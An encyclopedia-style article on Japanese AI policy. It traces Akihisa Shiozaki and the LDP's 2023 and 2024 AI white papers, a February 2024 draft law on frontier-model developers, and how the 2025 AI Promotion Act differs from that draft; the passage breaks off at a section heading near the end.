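# Akihisa Shiozaki and the Liberal Democratic Party's AI white papers and draft AI law

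## Shiozaki, the party's AI team and the 2023 white paper

Akihisa Shiozaki is a Japanese lawyer and politician who has helped run the artificial intelligence (AI) policy groups of the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), Japan's main ruling party. The party published white papers on AI in 2023, 2024 and 2026, and in February 2024 its AI team received a draft law for developers of the most powerful models. The white papers are party policy proposals and do not bind the government, which developed the AI Promotion Act of 2025 through its own process.

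Shiozaki entered the House of Representatives in November 2021, for the first district of Ehime in western Japan. He came to AI from a background in regulation and corporate crisis management. WebX's *Akihisa Shiozaki*, a speaker biography from a July 2023 technology conference, lists among his cases the investigation into the rigging of the LIBOR and TIBOR interest rates, a car-parts maker's worldwide recall, and work representing the former Olympus chief executive who exposed the company's accounting scandal. He was also a senior policy adviser in the Prime Minister's office in 2006 and 2007. He holds a law degree from Tokyo, a master's in international policy from Stanford and an MBA from Wharton.

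### The project team

The LDP does its policy work in layers. The Policy Research Council sits at the top. Beneath it is the Headquarters for the Promotion of Digital Society, which wrote the Liberal Democratic Party's *デジタル・ニッポン2023* (2023), a plan for digital government. Beneath the headquarters, project teams take up single subjects. The one that matters here is the Project Team on the Evolution and Implementation of AIs, or AI Project Team. Masaaki Taira chaired it and Shiozaki was its secretary-general, the member who organises a team's work under its chair. (The secretary-general of the whole party is a different and far grander office.)

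Taira had already tried the format with a party team on non-fungible tokens, a kind of digital ownership certificate. He became its chair on 26 January 2022. A white paper followed on 30 March, according to TEAMZ's *Masaaki Taira*, another speaker biography. The AI team kept to almost the same schedule a year later.

A team's text becomes party policy when the Policy Research Council approves it. Taira announced the AI paper's approval in a social media post, which *AI web3 White Paper*, by the blogger nishio, reproduces along with the party's news item. On 9 May 2023 the AI team and its sister team on web3 (internet services built on blockchains) handed their white papers to Prime Minister Fumio Kishida at his office. The ministries did not have to follow the papers, but they had some reason to pay attention, since by long custom a Japanese cabinet clears its bills with the ruling party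 before sending them to the Diet, the national parliament.

### Making the white paper

The party set up the AI team on 3 February 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the team held the first of seven hearings that day. An annex to the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI ホワイトペーパー* (2023), the Japanese draft of 30 March, lists the dates and guests. Officials from the Cabinet Office and the Digital Agency spoke at the first hearing, as did Hiroyuki Sanbe, a partner at the law firm Atsumi & Sakai. Yutaka Matsuo, a professor of engineering at the University of Tokyo, and Kazuto Ataka of Keio University spoke two weeks later. Matsuo told the members that AI would probably affect nearly all existing white-collar work.

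At a session on regulation on 22 February, the team heard again from the Digital Agency, and from a trade association for companies that sell AI contract review. In March it heard Joichi Ito of the Chiba Institute of Technology and Kojin Oshiba, co-founder of the security company Robust Intelligence, who spoke on risk and governance. Hiroaki Kitano of Sony Computer Science Laboratories and Toru Nishikawa of the AI company Preferred Networks discussed data and computing power. Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary explained ChatGPT, Koiti Hasida of the University of Tokyo presented his work on personal AI, and Ren Ito, chief operating officer of the image-generation company Stability AI, closed the series on 23 March. The guests were officials, engineers, business people and a lawyer. No consumer group, trade union or human rights organisation is on the guest list, although the paper lists human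 rights first among the risks.

A complete draft existed one week after the last hearing, so the writing must have begun while the hearings were still going on. The team thanked a working group of outside specialists for helping a great deal to set out the issues and write the text, and it listed the members: Takuya Kudo of the consultancy McKinsey and four lawyers, Sanbe, Atsushi Okada of Mori Hamada & Matsumoto, Keiji Tonomura of Nagashima Ohno & Tsunematsu, and Masaharu Koyano, who ran the group's secretariat. The draft is stamped "strictly confidential", but Sanbe (2023), in *AI White Paper*, a notice on his firm's website, announced its publication on the day it was dated. According to the notice, the text included his working group's recommendations, and the firm filed it with Sanbe as author. Two weeks later the team dropped the word "draft". The file name of the Liberal Democratic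 Party's *AI ホワイトペーパー（要旨）* (2023), the Japanese summary, marks it as final on 13 April.

The draft does not name Shiozaki, or anyone else on the team except Taira, the team's chair. The party's English translation names Taira and the four lawyers but not Shiozaki, and the news item about the meeting with Kishida mentions only Taira and Takuya Hirai, the head of the digital headquarters. McCain Institute's *Akihisa Shiozaki*, an undated biography from an American policy institute, calls him the white paper's "lead author" and credits him with a central role in the Hiroshima AI Process, the talks on generative AI that the G7 countries began in 2023. Such biographies tend to be generous, and the subject's own office often supplies them. A secretary-general does work close to the text, so it is quite plausible that Shiozaki had a leading part in shaping it. But the party credited the drafting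 help to the working group, and this evidence does not show that he wrote any particular passage.

Nikkei's *生成AI日経コンソーシアム始動* (2023), the newspaper's account of a symposium it held on 13 June 2023, gives Shiozaki's title as secretary-general of the AI team. In July, WebX listed him as secretary-general of both the AI team and the web3 team. Neither source gives the dates he took up or left the post. The Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *List of Parliamentary Vice-Ministers* places him at the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare under Shigeru Ishiba's first cabinet, which took office in October 2024.

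### The argument for some hard law

The white paper's last chapter, on regulation, questioned Japan's settled policy of relying on soft law for AI, meaning guidelines and other guidance that create no enforceable duties. The government had followed this policy since 2019, when it adopted a set of principles for human-centred AI. Hard law, meaning legislation that creates enforceable duties, applied to AI only through statutes for particular fields such as medicine and transport. Nobody in government was considering a hard law for AI in general.

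The team thought the conditions behind this policy were disappearing. AI products would increasingly cross borders, and the leading foundation models (models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks) ran mainly on American and European platforms. Security risks, including military use, were also growing. The team concluded that the risk of choosing a framework wholly unlike those of Europe and the United States would sooner or later exceed the benefit. The white paper's opening chapter had already identified that risk as the isolation of Japan's AI market.

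This is mostly an argument about trade, and someone who believed that soft law protected the Japanese public adequately could still accept it. It depends heavily on Europe and America moving in roughly the same direction, because otherwise there is no single foreign framework for Japan to resemble. The team believed they were, writing that the two were cooperating on the basis of shared values and had begun to aim for compatible laws. It did not estimate the costs on either side, and it gave no date more specific than "sooner or later".

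Sanbe made nearly the same case under his own name at the Nikkei symposium. He said that exports, investment and mergers all require an AI law similar to those of America and Europe, and that companies should treat compliance with a suitable law as a weapon and a shield. He disagreed both with those who wanted no law in Japan and with those who wanted a very strict one. He may have helped write the chapter, since he spoke at the team's first hearing and then sat in its working group, but the white paper does not identify who wrote each part.

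Harm does come into the chapter, in the choice of what to regulate. The team sorted the risks that foreign legislators were discussing into three classes:

- violations of human rights, health and safety, such as crime committed with AI, the exploitation of children or disabled people, and state surveillance of citizens;
- threats to national security, such as military use, cyberattacks, disinformation, and the leakage of data and technology abroad;
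- improper interference in democracy, such as foreign meddling in elections, deepfakes of politicians, or floods of machine-written comments on a bill.

For these areas, the team asked the government to study the rules under consideration in the EU, the United States and China, and then to examine concretely what measures Japan needed, including legal regulation. The team did not propose a regulator, penalties or a threshold at which a model would come under a law.

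The same chapter also contains several proposals for lighter regulation. The team accepted that binding law alone could not keep up with such fast-moving technology, and wanted guidelines and standards alongside it, with regular updates. On copyright and generative AI, it suggested only guidelines. It wanted quicker use of existing procedures for relaxing rules, such as the regulatory sandbox, in which a company may test a new service under supervision. It also supported the Digital Agency's campaign against "analogue regulations", which require paper documents, visual inspection or a person on site. It said schools needed a prompt decision on whether pupils could use language models at all.

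### Computing power, data and government use

Most of the white paper concerned growth. The team noted that a Swiss institute ranked Japan 29th of 63 countries in digital competitiveness and last in the use of data. Most of the experts it consulted agreed that Japan could not easily build a competitive foundation model on its own in the short term, so the team recommended building on foreign models first while continuing to fund basic research at home. It cited research in which performance jumped once training used between 10^22 and 10^24 arithmetic operations, a scale few Japanese companies or laboratories could afford, and proposed shared national computing facilities modelled on a cloud service at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. It asked public bodies to archive their data in a form that models could use, and wanted more Japanese text in the training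 data of both domestic and foreign models. Image generators trained abroad were drawing Japan badly, and the team worried that weak performance on Japanese matters would become an economic handicap. It wanted the government to be an early user of AI, with pilot projects in drafting ministers' answers in the Diet, writing minutes and checking application forms, and a specialist team to help ministries adopt the tools. It also called for a new national AI strategy to cover all these measures and a single "command tower" to direct it.

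### What Shiozaki said in 2023

In his reported speeches that year, Shiozaki talked chiefly about how Japan could compete. He made the case most fully in the opening address at the Nikkei symposium. (Nikkei printed the speakers' names separately from their speeches, so the attribution to him is inferred, but the only other speeches in that group are company presentations.) Some people hoped for a "Hinomaru LLM", a national large language model built by government and industry together. Shiozaki thought it dangerous to stake everything on that and more rational to work with the leading foreign companies. He argued that domestic technology would grow if Japan pursued use and applied research at the same time.

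He summed this up as a move "from Sekigahara to Okehazama". Two huge armies fought at Sekigahara in 1600, while at Okehazama in 1560 Oda Nobunaga beat a much larger force by surprise. He thought Japan should fight as Nobunaga did, with a small and able force, quick decisions and knowledge of the ground. He counted the country's own troubles as part of that ground, because a shrinking population would oblige Japan to find uses for AI before other countries had to. He said the government would secure computing resources and look for ways to give companies access to Japanese digital data held by the National Diet Library and others.

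Shiozaki drew on military history again that summer at the New Context Conference in Tokyo, where he compared a "Japanese ChatGPT" to the Yamato, the largest battleship of the Second World War, which American aircraft sank in 1945. CNET Japan reported in its headline that Japan would not build the Yamato again, according to *We won't build the Battleship Yamato anymore*, for which nishio translated the headline and opening lines by machine. Shiozaki also explained the party's proposals and the Hiroshima AI Process to the audience, which falls short of the central role in that process that the McCain Institute gives him.

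Shiozaki was due to address an English-speaking audience at the WebX conference on 25 July, in a discussion of web3 and AI with Marc Mathieu of the software company Salesforce. In the programme, the organisers describe him as knowing "all too well" that Japan must master both technologies.

All of this agrees closely with the white paper's chapter on development. His speeches reflected much less of the chapter on regulation. At the Nikkei symposium he spent half a sentence on the subject, saying that Japan would meet the risks with suitable regulation while it looked for its way to win. He did not say whether he meant a statute.

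### What the government took up

The government began to organise itself after the draft white paper was public but before Kishida received the paper. The Cabinet Office gathered the relevant ministries in an AI Strategy Team, which was to meet for the first time on 24 April, as The Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Government Establishes 'AI Strategy Team' to Respond to ChatGPT Spread* reported from the Japanese press. An AI Strategy Council of outside experts followed in May, chaired by Matsuo. The council's *AIに関する暫定的な論点整理* (2023), a provisional paper on the issues dated 26 May, lists Kitano and Okada among the members. So three of the council's eight members had either testified to the LDP team or helped to write its white paper. The Cabinet Office's English summary of the issues paper put the council and the strategy team at the centre of AI policy, which is close to the command tower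 the party had asked for.

The white paper wanted a new national AI strategy and complained that the government planned none for 2023, only a chapter in its general innovation strategy. The AI Strategy Council's May paper listed issues for officials to consider. The promise to support generative AI and strengthen domestic development came in the draft of that same innovation strategy, as Digital Watch's *Japan’s draft Integrated Innovation Strategy 2023* reported. The government moved faster on the white paper's practical proposals. By 8 September, according to the council's *第5回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), the council had received reports on the capacity to develop AI, ministries' own use of generative AI, and access to language data for training.

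The Liberal Democratic Party's *AIホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (April 2024) reported that most of the 2023 proposals had been carried out or were under way, and called the 2023 paper the "Big Bang" of Japanese AI. This was the party's assessment of its own work. The overlap of people makes some influence likely, but the ministries were also under pressure from ChatGPT and Japan's turn in the G7 chair, and they might well have bought computing power and drawn up rules for chatbots without any white paper.

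In 2023 the government broadly relied on soft law rather than legislation. At the council's first meeting, one member wanted the risks dealt with through soft law as far as possible, according to Cabinet Office minutes. In June the council told two ministries to merge their existing AI guidelines and update them for generative AI, which led to the non-binding AI Guidelines for Business of April 2024. The ruling party began to consider legislation in early 2024, according to *Norms in New Technological Domains*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

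## The February 2024 draft law for developers of powerful models

In February 2024 Nikkei reported that the LDP would ask the government to introduce a law on generative AI before the end of the year. The AI Project Team would draft preliminary rules, including penalties, for foundation model developers such as OpenAI. Sugiyama and Komiya relayed the story for Reuters in *Japan's ruling party pushes for AI legislation within 2024, Nikkei reports*, writing that the party wanted to address disinformation and the infringement of rights.

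In February 2024 the team received *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案*, a set of nineteen slides by four lawyers and a law professor (Tonomura, Okada, Ikegai and colleagues, 2024). The slides outline a statute provisionally titled "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI". They contain no statutory wording, and they list points still to be decided for most of the provisions. *Publishing of a working draft of a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI"* (Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute, 2024), an English account from the research arm of Sanbe's law firm, describes the draft as a private proposal submitted to the team. Its submission did not make it the policy of the team or the party.

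### Why the authors wanted a law

The 2023 white paper argued for some hard law mainly on trade grounds. The February 2024 draft focused more on how much the Japanese government would know about a powerful model when something went wrong, and it set out two scenarios.

In the first scenario, a large American company operates a frontier model, one of the most capable foundation models, in Japan. In normal times it voluntarily gives the Japanese government some information, in line with the Hiroshima AI Process. After an accident, the company answers the American and European authorities first because they have legal powers over it. Japanese officials receive less information, and later, while the damage spreads. In the second scenario, the developer comes from an emerging country outside the Hiroshima process. Japanese officials know nothing about its model's specifications, training data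 or security, so they cannot assess the risk.

The first scenario is believable. A company facing a legal deadline from the EU and a nonbinding request from Japan will probably deal with the EU first, although the authors gave no example of this. The second is harder for a Japanese law to fix. A developer that ignores international frameworks may ignore Japanese ones too, and if it has no staff or assets in Japan, a fine is difficult to collect. Officials could at least publish that it had not complied, and Japanese customers might act on that.

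The authors also argued that Japan was falling out of step. The EU had reached political agreement on its AI Act in December 2023. China had regulated generative AI services since August 2023, with compulsory safety assessments for those able to shape public opinion. The evidence that the United States had moved to hard law was weaker. The authors acknowledged that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 bound only federal agencies, so they relied on a rule that the Commerce Department had only proposed, on 29 January 2024. It would require cloud providers to report when foreign customers trained certain powerful models, with criminal penalties for breaches.

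### Which developers the law would cover

The draft law divided the AI business into developers, providers who offer services built on models, and users. It would place duties only on developers that the government had designated. Designation would depend on the scale and purpose of the developer's foundation model. The draft suggested judging scale by the number of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) or the training data, and purpose by whether the model was meant for general use. A very large model that only forecasts the weather might therefore escape designation because of its purpose, and a small general chatbot because of its scale.

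The draft law gives no figure for either test. Any figure would have drawbacks, because a parameter count is a rough guide to danger and developers keep making smaller models more capable. But a company knows its own model's parameter count, and an official can check it.

The draft also left open how the government would identify the models. The government could designate developers on its own initiative, but companies often keep the size of their models secret, so officials might need powers to investigate. Alternatively, the law could require developers to notify the government first, in which case it would need a penalty for those who didn't. The draft's geographic reach was also unsettled. One option was to cover only models used in services offered in Japan, including those of foreign developers. The draft also listed as unresolved whether regulating foundation model developers was necessary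 or permissible at all.

### The seven duties

A designated developer would have to set up arrangements to do seven things:

1. Test the safety of AI in especially high-risk areas, using both its own staff and outsiders. This includes red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.
2. Share information about risks with other companies and with governments.
3. Invest in cybersecurity to protect unpublished weights, the trained values that make up a model. A thief who has them can run the model without the developer.
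4. Get third parties to look for vulnerabilities and report them.
5. Adopt some means of telling users when generative AI is in use.
6. Publish what its AI can do and where its limits lie.
7. Promote research on the risks that AI poses to society.

The list comes almost entirely from the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the US government in 2023. Tonomura and colleagues printed the two side by side and counted fifteen companies and eight commitments. They left out only the promise to build frontier systems that help with society's greatest challenges. The opening part of their draft gives a similar task to the state. It covers public-private partnerships, research grants, the training and recruitment of specialists, and a stronger Japan AI Safety Institute, which the government set up that same month.

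The Japanese versions are shorter and often vaguer. The American text names misuse, societal risks and national security as areas for testing, with biology and cyberattacks as examples, while the draft refers only to "especially high-risk areas". The companies had also promised to protect against insiders as well as outside attackers, and to develop tools such as watermarks to mark AI-generated sound and images. On marking, the draft calls only for some kind of notice to users. Detailed standards could restore all of these specifics.

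The biggest American developers had already promised to do the things on the borrowed list, so they could hardly call them unreasonable. But some of the promises are awkward as legal duties. For example, it is hard to know what would count as breaking a duty to promote research on social risks.

The duties also concern arrangements rather than results. None of them specifies what a developer must do when a test goes badly. A company could find that its model gives real help to someone making a biological weapon, share the finding with the government, publish a description of the model's abilities and release it anyway, without clearly breaking any of the seven duties. The government could ask for corrections "in certain cases", but the draft did not specify which.

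### Standards, reports and penalties

The statute would state each duty in general terms. Companies or industry bodies would then write and publish detailed standards and codes of conduct, covering matters such as the scale and frequency of red-team tests or the necessary level of cybersecurity. This arrangement is called co-regulation. Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute explained the choice by the speed of technical change, which a statute could not match. The approach had two precedents. Under the EU's AI Act, European standards bodies turn broad legal requirements into technical ones, and Japan already had a law on large digital platforms that combined designation with regular reports and government review.

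One worry is that the companies would write the standards they have to meet. Only a few developers would meet the test for designation, and they would also have most of the knowledge needed to write the standards. The proposal partly addressed this problem by raising the questions of whether the law should require codes of conduct drawn up with other interested parties, as the European Commission arranges under the Digital Services Act, and whether private bodies should certify developers. But it included no step for the government to approve or reject a standard, and no fallback if industry wrote a weak one or none.

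Each designated developer would report regularly on its compliance, either to the government or to a third party such as the Japan AI Safety Institute. The government would review the report, could consult other interested parties, and would publish its assessment. It could then ask the developer to fix any problems. The draft also left open whether developers should have to publish their own reports.

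If a developer failed to comply, or if there was an incident, officials could demand further information and inspect its premises. It is these powers that address the first scenario, because a yearly report would be of little use during an accident.

Penalties would include administrative fines and criminal punishment, in amounts to be decided later. The slides are inconsistent about which breaches would be penalized. One slide refers to breaches of the reporting duty and of government orders, while the summary at the end refers to breaches of duties and orders in general. A developer that skipped its red-team tests but reported this might be penalized at once under the summary's broader wording, but under the narrower wording it would face no penalty unless it disobeyed an order. Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute took the narrower reading. Private certifiers, if the law provided for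 any, could also suspend or withdraw a developer's certificate.

### A large developer and a small one

Suppose an American company releases a general-purpose model well above the threshold the government has chosen, and Japanese businesses start buying access to it. If the law works by notification, the company notifies the government, which then designates it. The company next consults the industry code for the seven duties, which, say, calls for red teaming by outsiders before every major release. The company tests its next version only with its own staff, and its regular report to the Japan AI Safety Institute shows this.

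The reviewers notice, and the government publishes its assessment and asks the company to bring in outside testers. If the company does nothing, officials can demand more information and visit its offices. If it then defies an order or hides what it has done, it risks a fine or prosecution. The model stays on sale throughout, because the draft gives the government no power to take it off the market, unless one reads such a power into the request for corrections.

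A start-up in Osaka that trains a small model to read dental X-rays would not have to notify anyone and would have none of the seven duties, because its model is neither large nor general. The ordinary law on medical devices would still apply to it. A second start-up that builds a customer-service tool on the American company's model would be a provider, and the duties would stay with the American developer.

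Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute wrote that the draft was not intended to include small models or start-ups. Most start-ups would be excluded, but only because their models would not meet the test. The slides have no exemption for young or small companies, so a start-up with enough money to train a very large general model would be covered. A company that further trains a large foreign model on Japanese text might also count as a developer, because the diagram in the slides groups those who train models with those who develop them. The slides give no threshold for how much further training would be enough.

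### How far the draft resembled European law

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI and places strict conditions on others that it classes as high-risk, with fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Japanese draft has no such bans or high-risk list. Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute pointed out that the draft would not have immediately banned or restricted particular models or services because of their content.

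The AI Act also has rules for general-purpose models, however, and these are much closer to the Japanese draft. Developers of the models with the widest effects must assess and reduce the risks those models create. The Japanese drafters wanted their own standards to draw on the European rules and on American guidance, so a large developer could probably have reused much of its European paperwork in Japan. That would have partly provided the compatibility with foreign law that the 2023 white paper had asked for.

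The draft law left the uses of AI to existing statutes and to voluntary guidance such as the AI Guidelines for Business, which were then still in draft. For example, an employer who sorts job applications with AI has duties under the European law but would have had none under this draft.

This made the draft much narrower than the white paper's list of dangers. The human rights violations at the top of that list come mostly from how people use a system, often one well below the frontier, and the draft would have addressed them only indirectly. It was better suited to risks that begin with the model itself, such as stolen weights or help with a cyberattack. A narrow law is easier to pass and enforce, and the drafters could fairly reply that other statutes already dealt with many harmful uses. However, they did not review those statutes to show they were adequate.

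BSA, a trade association of software companies, announced formal recommendations on the draft in a notice dated 11 April (*Japan*, 2024) and thanked the AI Project Team for its leadership. The draft included penalties, but the AI Promotion Act of 2025 has none, as One Asia Lawyers Group noted in a newsletter on the Act (August 2026).

### Who wrote it, and where Shiozaki was

The title slide credits volunteers from the team's working group and gives five names: the lawyers Keiji Tonomura, Atsushi Okada, Hayato Maruta and Masaharu Koyano, and Naoto Ikegai, a professor at Hitotsubashi University. Sanbe is not listed. Tonomura, Okada and Koyano had also worked on the 2023 white paper.

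Okada already sat on the government's AI Strategy Council, and co-authors Ikegai and Tonomura soon joined a new government study group on AI regulation. The Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第11回）・AI制度研究会（第1回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), the minutes of the two bodies' joint meeting on 2 August, lists both as members of the study group.

The slides do not mention Shiozaki. The politicians visibly connected with them are Taira, who has a copy on his website, and Masanao Ozaki, another LDP member, who posted the draft on his blog. Ozaki had stepped down as a parliamentary vice-minister in September 2023, according to the Digital Agency's *Retirement and Inauguration Ceremonies for Senior Vice-Ministers and Parliamentary Vice-Ministers* (2023).

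In the same month, Shiozaki had moved the other way, becoming parliamentary vice-minister at the health ministry, a junior ministerial post he still held when the draft appeared. His biography in the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Policy Recommendations to Bolster Japan's Healthcare Startup Ecosystem* (2024), dated 25 April, states that he "has also served" as the AI team's chief secretary, another translation of secretary-general. The wording suggests that he had left the role, but the biography doesn't give a date. LDP members normally hand over such party posts when they join the government, so he had probably left before the draft reached the team.

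It would therefore be wrong to call Shiozaki the bill's drafter. Even if he had kept the party post, organising a team is different from writing a proposal that five other people signed. The general praise he has received is not evidence that he wrote it. MLex's *Japan not seeking domestic AI replacement of US foundation models* calls him an architect of the party's AI policy, without referring to this draft. The McCain Institute credits him with a central role in the 2025 Act but does not mention the 2024 draft.

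Shiozaki may still have influenced the draft indirectly. He was the team's secretary-general when it first called for a study of legal regulation, and he worked with people who later wrote the draft. We don't know whether he discussed it with them or liked the result. No public statement by him on an AI law has been found from January to March 2024. As a vice-minister at the health ministry, he had good reason not to comment on a party proposal outside his field, so his silence is poor evidence of either support or opposition.

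That spring, Shiozaki worked on AI as an industry for Japan to build. On 5 February the health ministry set up a project team on healthcare start-ups. Shiozaki led it, and its members included doctors, investors, entrepreneurs and lawyers. The team's interim report made eighteen proposals, three of them on digital medicine and AI. The world market for medical AI was not yet settled, and the team wanted to help companies launch in Japan first and expand abroad later. It saw Japan's ageing population and the health data from its universal insurance system as advantages. Shiozaki had made much the same case at the Nikkei symposium.

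## From the draft law to the AI Promotion Act of 2025

The AI Project Team finished its second white paper on 11 April 2024, eight weeks after it received the draft law. In it the Liberal Democratic Party set a new goal of making Japan "the world's most AI-friendly country", meaning the one that best understood AI and where companies could most easily develop and use it. Most of the paper dealt with ways to reach this goal, such as more data centres, a successor to the Fugaku supercomputer, access to public data and help for start-ups. An annex lists 33 sessions since the previous April, whose speakers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia and Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher from Montreal.

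On safety, the party started from voluntary action. Companies would assess and reduce their own risks under the AI Guidelines for Business, because rigid rules might always lag behind the technology. For models with extremely large risks, however, the party asked the government to create the "minimum necessary" legal framework, drawing on the February draft, whose outline it printed as an annex. In the opening chapter it wrote only that Japan needed to consider hard law, but in the chapter on safety it called some legal duties on safety and transparency necessary. It left the government to decide which models the law would cover and what their developers would have to do, so it took up the idea of the draft law without committing itself to the seven duties.

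In *Can Japan Become the 'World's Most AI-friendly Country'?*, published in The Diplomat, Adam Bartley, Aiden Warren and Charles Hunt found the white paper far more concerned with growth than its predecessor. They reported a worry that Japanese companies could face restrictions in Europe and America if Japan's rules looked too lax, which had been the party's argument for hard law in 2023. They also mistook the white paper for a government document. It was a party document, so the government was free to leave out the law for frontier developers, and did so.

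### The study group's interim report

For a few months, the government seemed to be heading the same way as the party. In May 2024, the Cabinet Office's AI Strategy Team also recommended new rules for large foundation models, according to Hiroki Habuka in CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation* (2025). By early August, Kishida was promising that any new law would be friendly to innovation and business, according to the Japanese affairs website Japan Up Close (2024).

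The detailed work went to the government's AI Institutional Study Group, which Matsuo chaired and which included two people who had helped write the draft law. AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), the minutes of a joint meeting with the AI Strategy Council in December, also lists a consumer adviser among those attending. The party's 2023 hearings had not included one. The study group met seven times and heard from fifteen researchers, businesses and others, according to its one-page *Overviews of Interim Report*.

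The AI Strategic Council and the AI Institutional Study Group published a draft on 26 December 2024, translated into English as the *Interim Report*. Japan already had many relevant laws. Medical devices, electrical goods, personal data and copyright each had a statute and a responsible ministry, and the study group wanted to use these first to deal with AI. It wanted new legal restrictions only where the government could not expect voluntary efforts from companies.

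The study group recognized that penalties give officials coercive power and make a rule more likely to work. But a rule that restricts people's rights has to be precise, and lawmakers need time to make it so. The study group also thought Japanese companies took compliance so seriously that a new law might deter them even from research and products it allowed. It argued that a statute without penalties could still discipline companies by stating their responsibilities clearly.

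The study group also had doubts about size thresholds. The February draft had suggested counting parameters. The EU imposed extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and President Biden's executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26. The study group pointed out that some highly capable models no longer depended on scale. A few weeks later, the Chinese company DeepSeek caused a stir with a small, cheap and very capable model, which supported the group's point. But the objection applied only to choosing developers by the size of their models. The government could have kept the duties and designated developers by how their models performed in tests.

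The study group left the use of AI in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological or nuclear weapons to the ministries responsible for security, although these were among the dangers the February draft was best suited to address. The group wanted a statute to provide for a stronger central body, a national strategy, government guidelines, and a legal basis for asking companies, including foreign ones, for information. It accepted that new risks might require new law.

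The public consultation drew 4,557 comments, all but 340 of them from individuals, according to AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果* (2025). The final report came out on 4 February 2025. According to the Cabinet Office minutes, Taira, by then digital minister, told the members that the aim of becoming the most AI-friendly country would not change.

By that time the bill was well advanced. In November, officials prepared the Cabinet Office's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（仮称）* (2024) for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which vets government bills. The bill already had "promotion" in its title. The contents page lists general provisions, basic measures, a strategy, a headquarters and supplementary provisions, with no chapter on designated developers or penalties. Minoru Kiuchi, the science and technology minister, later said that the government had based the bill on the interim report, according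 to AI戦略会議's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025). But the dates suggest that officials prepared the bill and the report side by side.

### The government's case for a law

The cabinet sent the bill to the Diet on 28 February 2025, as Shinnosuke Fukuoka noted in Nishimura & Asahi's *AI新法を読み解く* (2025), a law firm newsletter. It justified the bill on two grounds, that Japan was behind in AI and that the public was uneasy about it. In 2023 private investment in AI came to about $0.7 billion in Japan, twelfth in the world, against $67.2 billion in the United States, according to the government's summary of the bill. The summary also gave these survey results:

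| | Japan | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals using generative AI | 9% | 46% | 35% | 56% |
| Companies using it in their work | 47% | 85% | 73% | 84% |
| People who think current rules make AI safe to use | 13% | 30% | 39% | 74% |
| People who think AI needs regulation | 77% | 67% | 65% | 56% |

Distrust of the rules may partly explain why the Japanese avoid AI, but Americans trusted their rules less than Germans did and used AI more. The last row is also awkward for the government. The Japanese wanted regulation more than the Americans, Germans or Chinese did, and the government cited this in support of a bill with very little regulation in it. The 77 per cent cannot count as support for the February draft either, because the question did not specify a kind of regulation.

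The bill passed a lower house committee in April with votes from the LDP, its partner Komeito and two opposition parties, the Constitutional Democrats and Nippon Ishin. The Communists and Reiwa voted against it, according to Japan Press Weekly's *JCP Shiokawa calls for banning military use of AI* (2025). The upper house passed it on 28 May, as The Japan News' *Japan's House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill* (2025) reported. Most of its general provisions took effect on 4 June and the rest on 1 September.

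### What the Act does

The AI Promotion Act has 28 articles and is available in English as Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025). It creates an AI strategy headquarters in the cabinet, which the prime minister chairs and every other minister belongs to. The headquarters drafts a basic plan for AI, which the whole cabinet must approve. The Act thus gives a legal basis to the "command tower" and national strategy that the party had requested in 2023.

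Article 13 requires the government to issue guidelines that follow international norms. Under Article 16, the government collects information on AI, analyses cases in which misuse has harmed people's rights, and uses the findings to give guidance and advice. Under Article 7, businesses that develop, provide or use AI are to try to use it actively to become more efficient and create new industries, and they "must cooperate" with the government's measures. Universities and citizens need only try to cooperate, and the Act has no penalty for anyone who refuses.

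The difference from the February 2024 draft is easiest to see point by point:

| | Draft law, February 2024 | AI Promotion Act, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of large general-purpose models, once the government designates them | All businesses that develop, provide or use AI, with weaker duties for universities and citizens |
| Duties | Seven, including red teaming and protection of model weights | Try to make active use of AI; cooperate with government measures |
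| Detailed standards | Industry writes them to fill out the statutory duties | The government issues guidelines |
| Reporting | Regular reports to the government or a third party | No regular reports; the government gathers information |
| After an incident | Officials can demand information and inspect premises | Officials analyse the case and offer guidance or advice |
| Sanctions | Fines and criminal penalties | None |

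So the Act covers far more businesses than the draft but requires much less of each. Under the draft, if an American company had only its own staff test a powerful new model, officials would have learned this from its regular report, and the company could have been fined for defying an order to correct it. Under the Act, the company files no report. If officials find out, they can advise it to bring in outside testers, but it can decline. They could tell the public, which might be enough to persuade a company with Japanese customers.

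The Act also does little to address the drafters' worry that, after an accident, an American developer would respond to EU authorities before Japanese ones. Japanese officials can now cite a statute when they ask for information, but the developer still has more to fear from the EU.

Neither the February draft's duties nor the Act mentions AI alignment by name, a gap that members of the Diet noticed. On 27 May the upper house's Cabinet Committee attached a twenty-item resolution to the bill, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案に対する附帯決議* (2025). The first item asks the government for research on alignment, which it defines as making AI act in line with human ethics, values and purposes. The lower house committee had used the same wording in its own resolution (2025). Such resolutions have no legal force, and the request came without a budget or a programme, so its effect depends on what the ministries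 choose to fund.

The upper house committee also asked the government to study effective measures for foreign companies and for businesses that ignore guidance, and to act on the results. It asked the government to consider risk-based regulation if new risks appeared that existing laws and guidelines could not handle. But it also wanted investigators to protect trade secrets and avoid heavy demands for disclosure. The Act itself requires the government to review how the law is working and make changes if necessary.

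### Why the binding duties went

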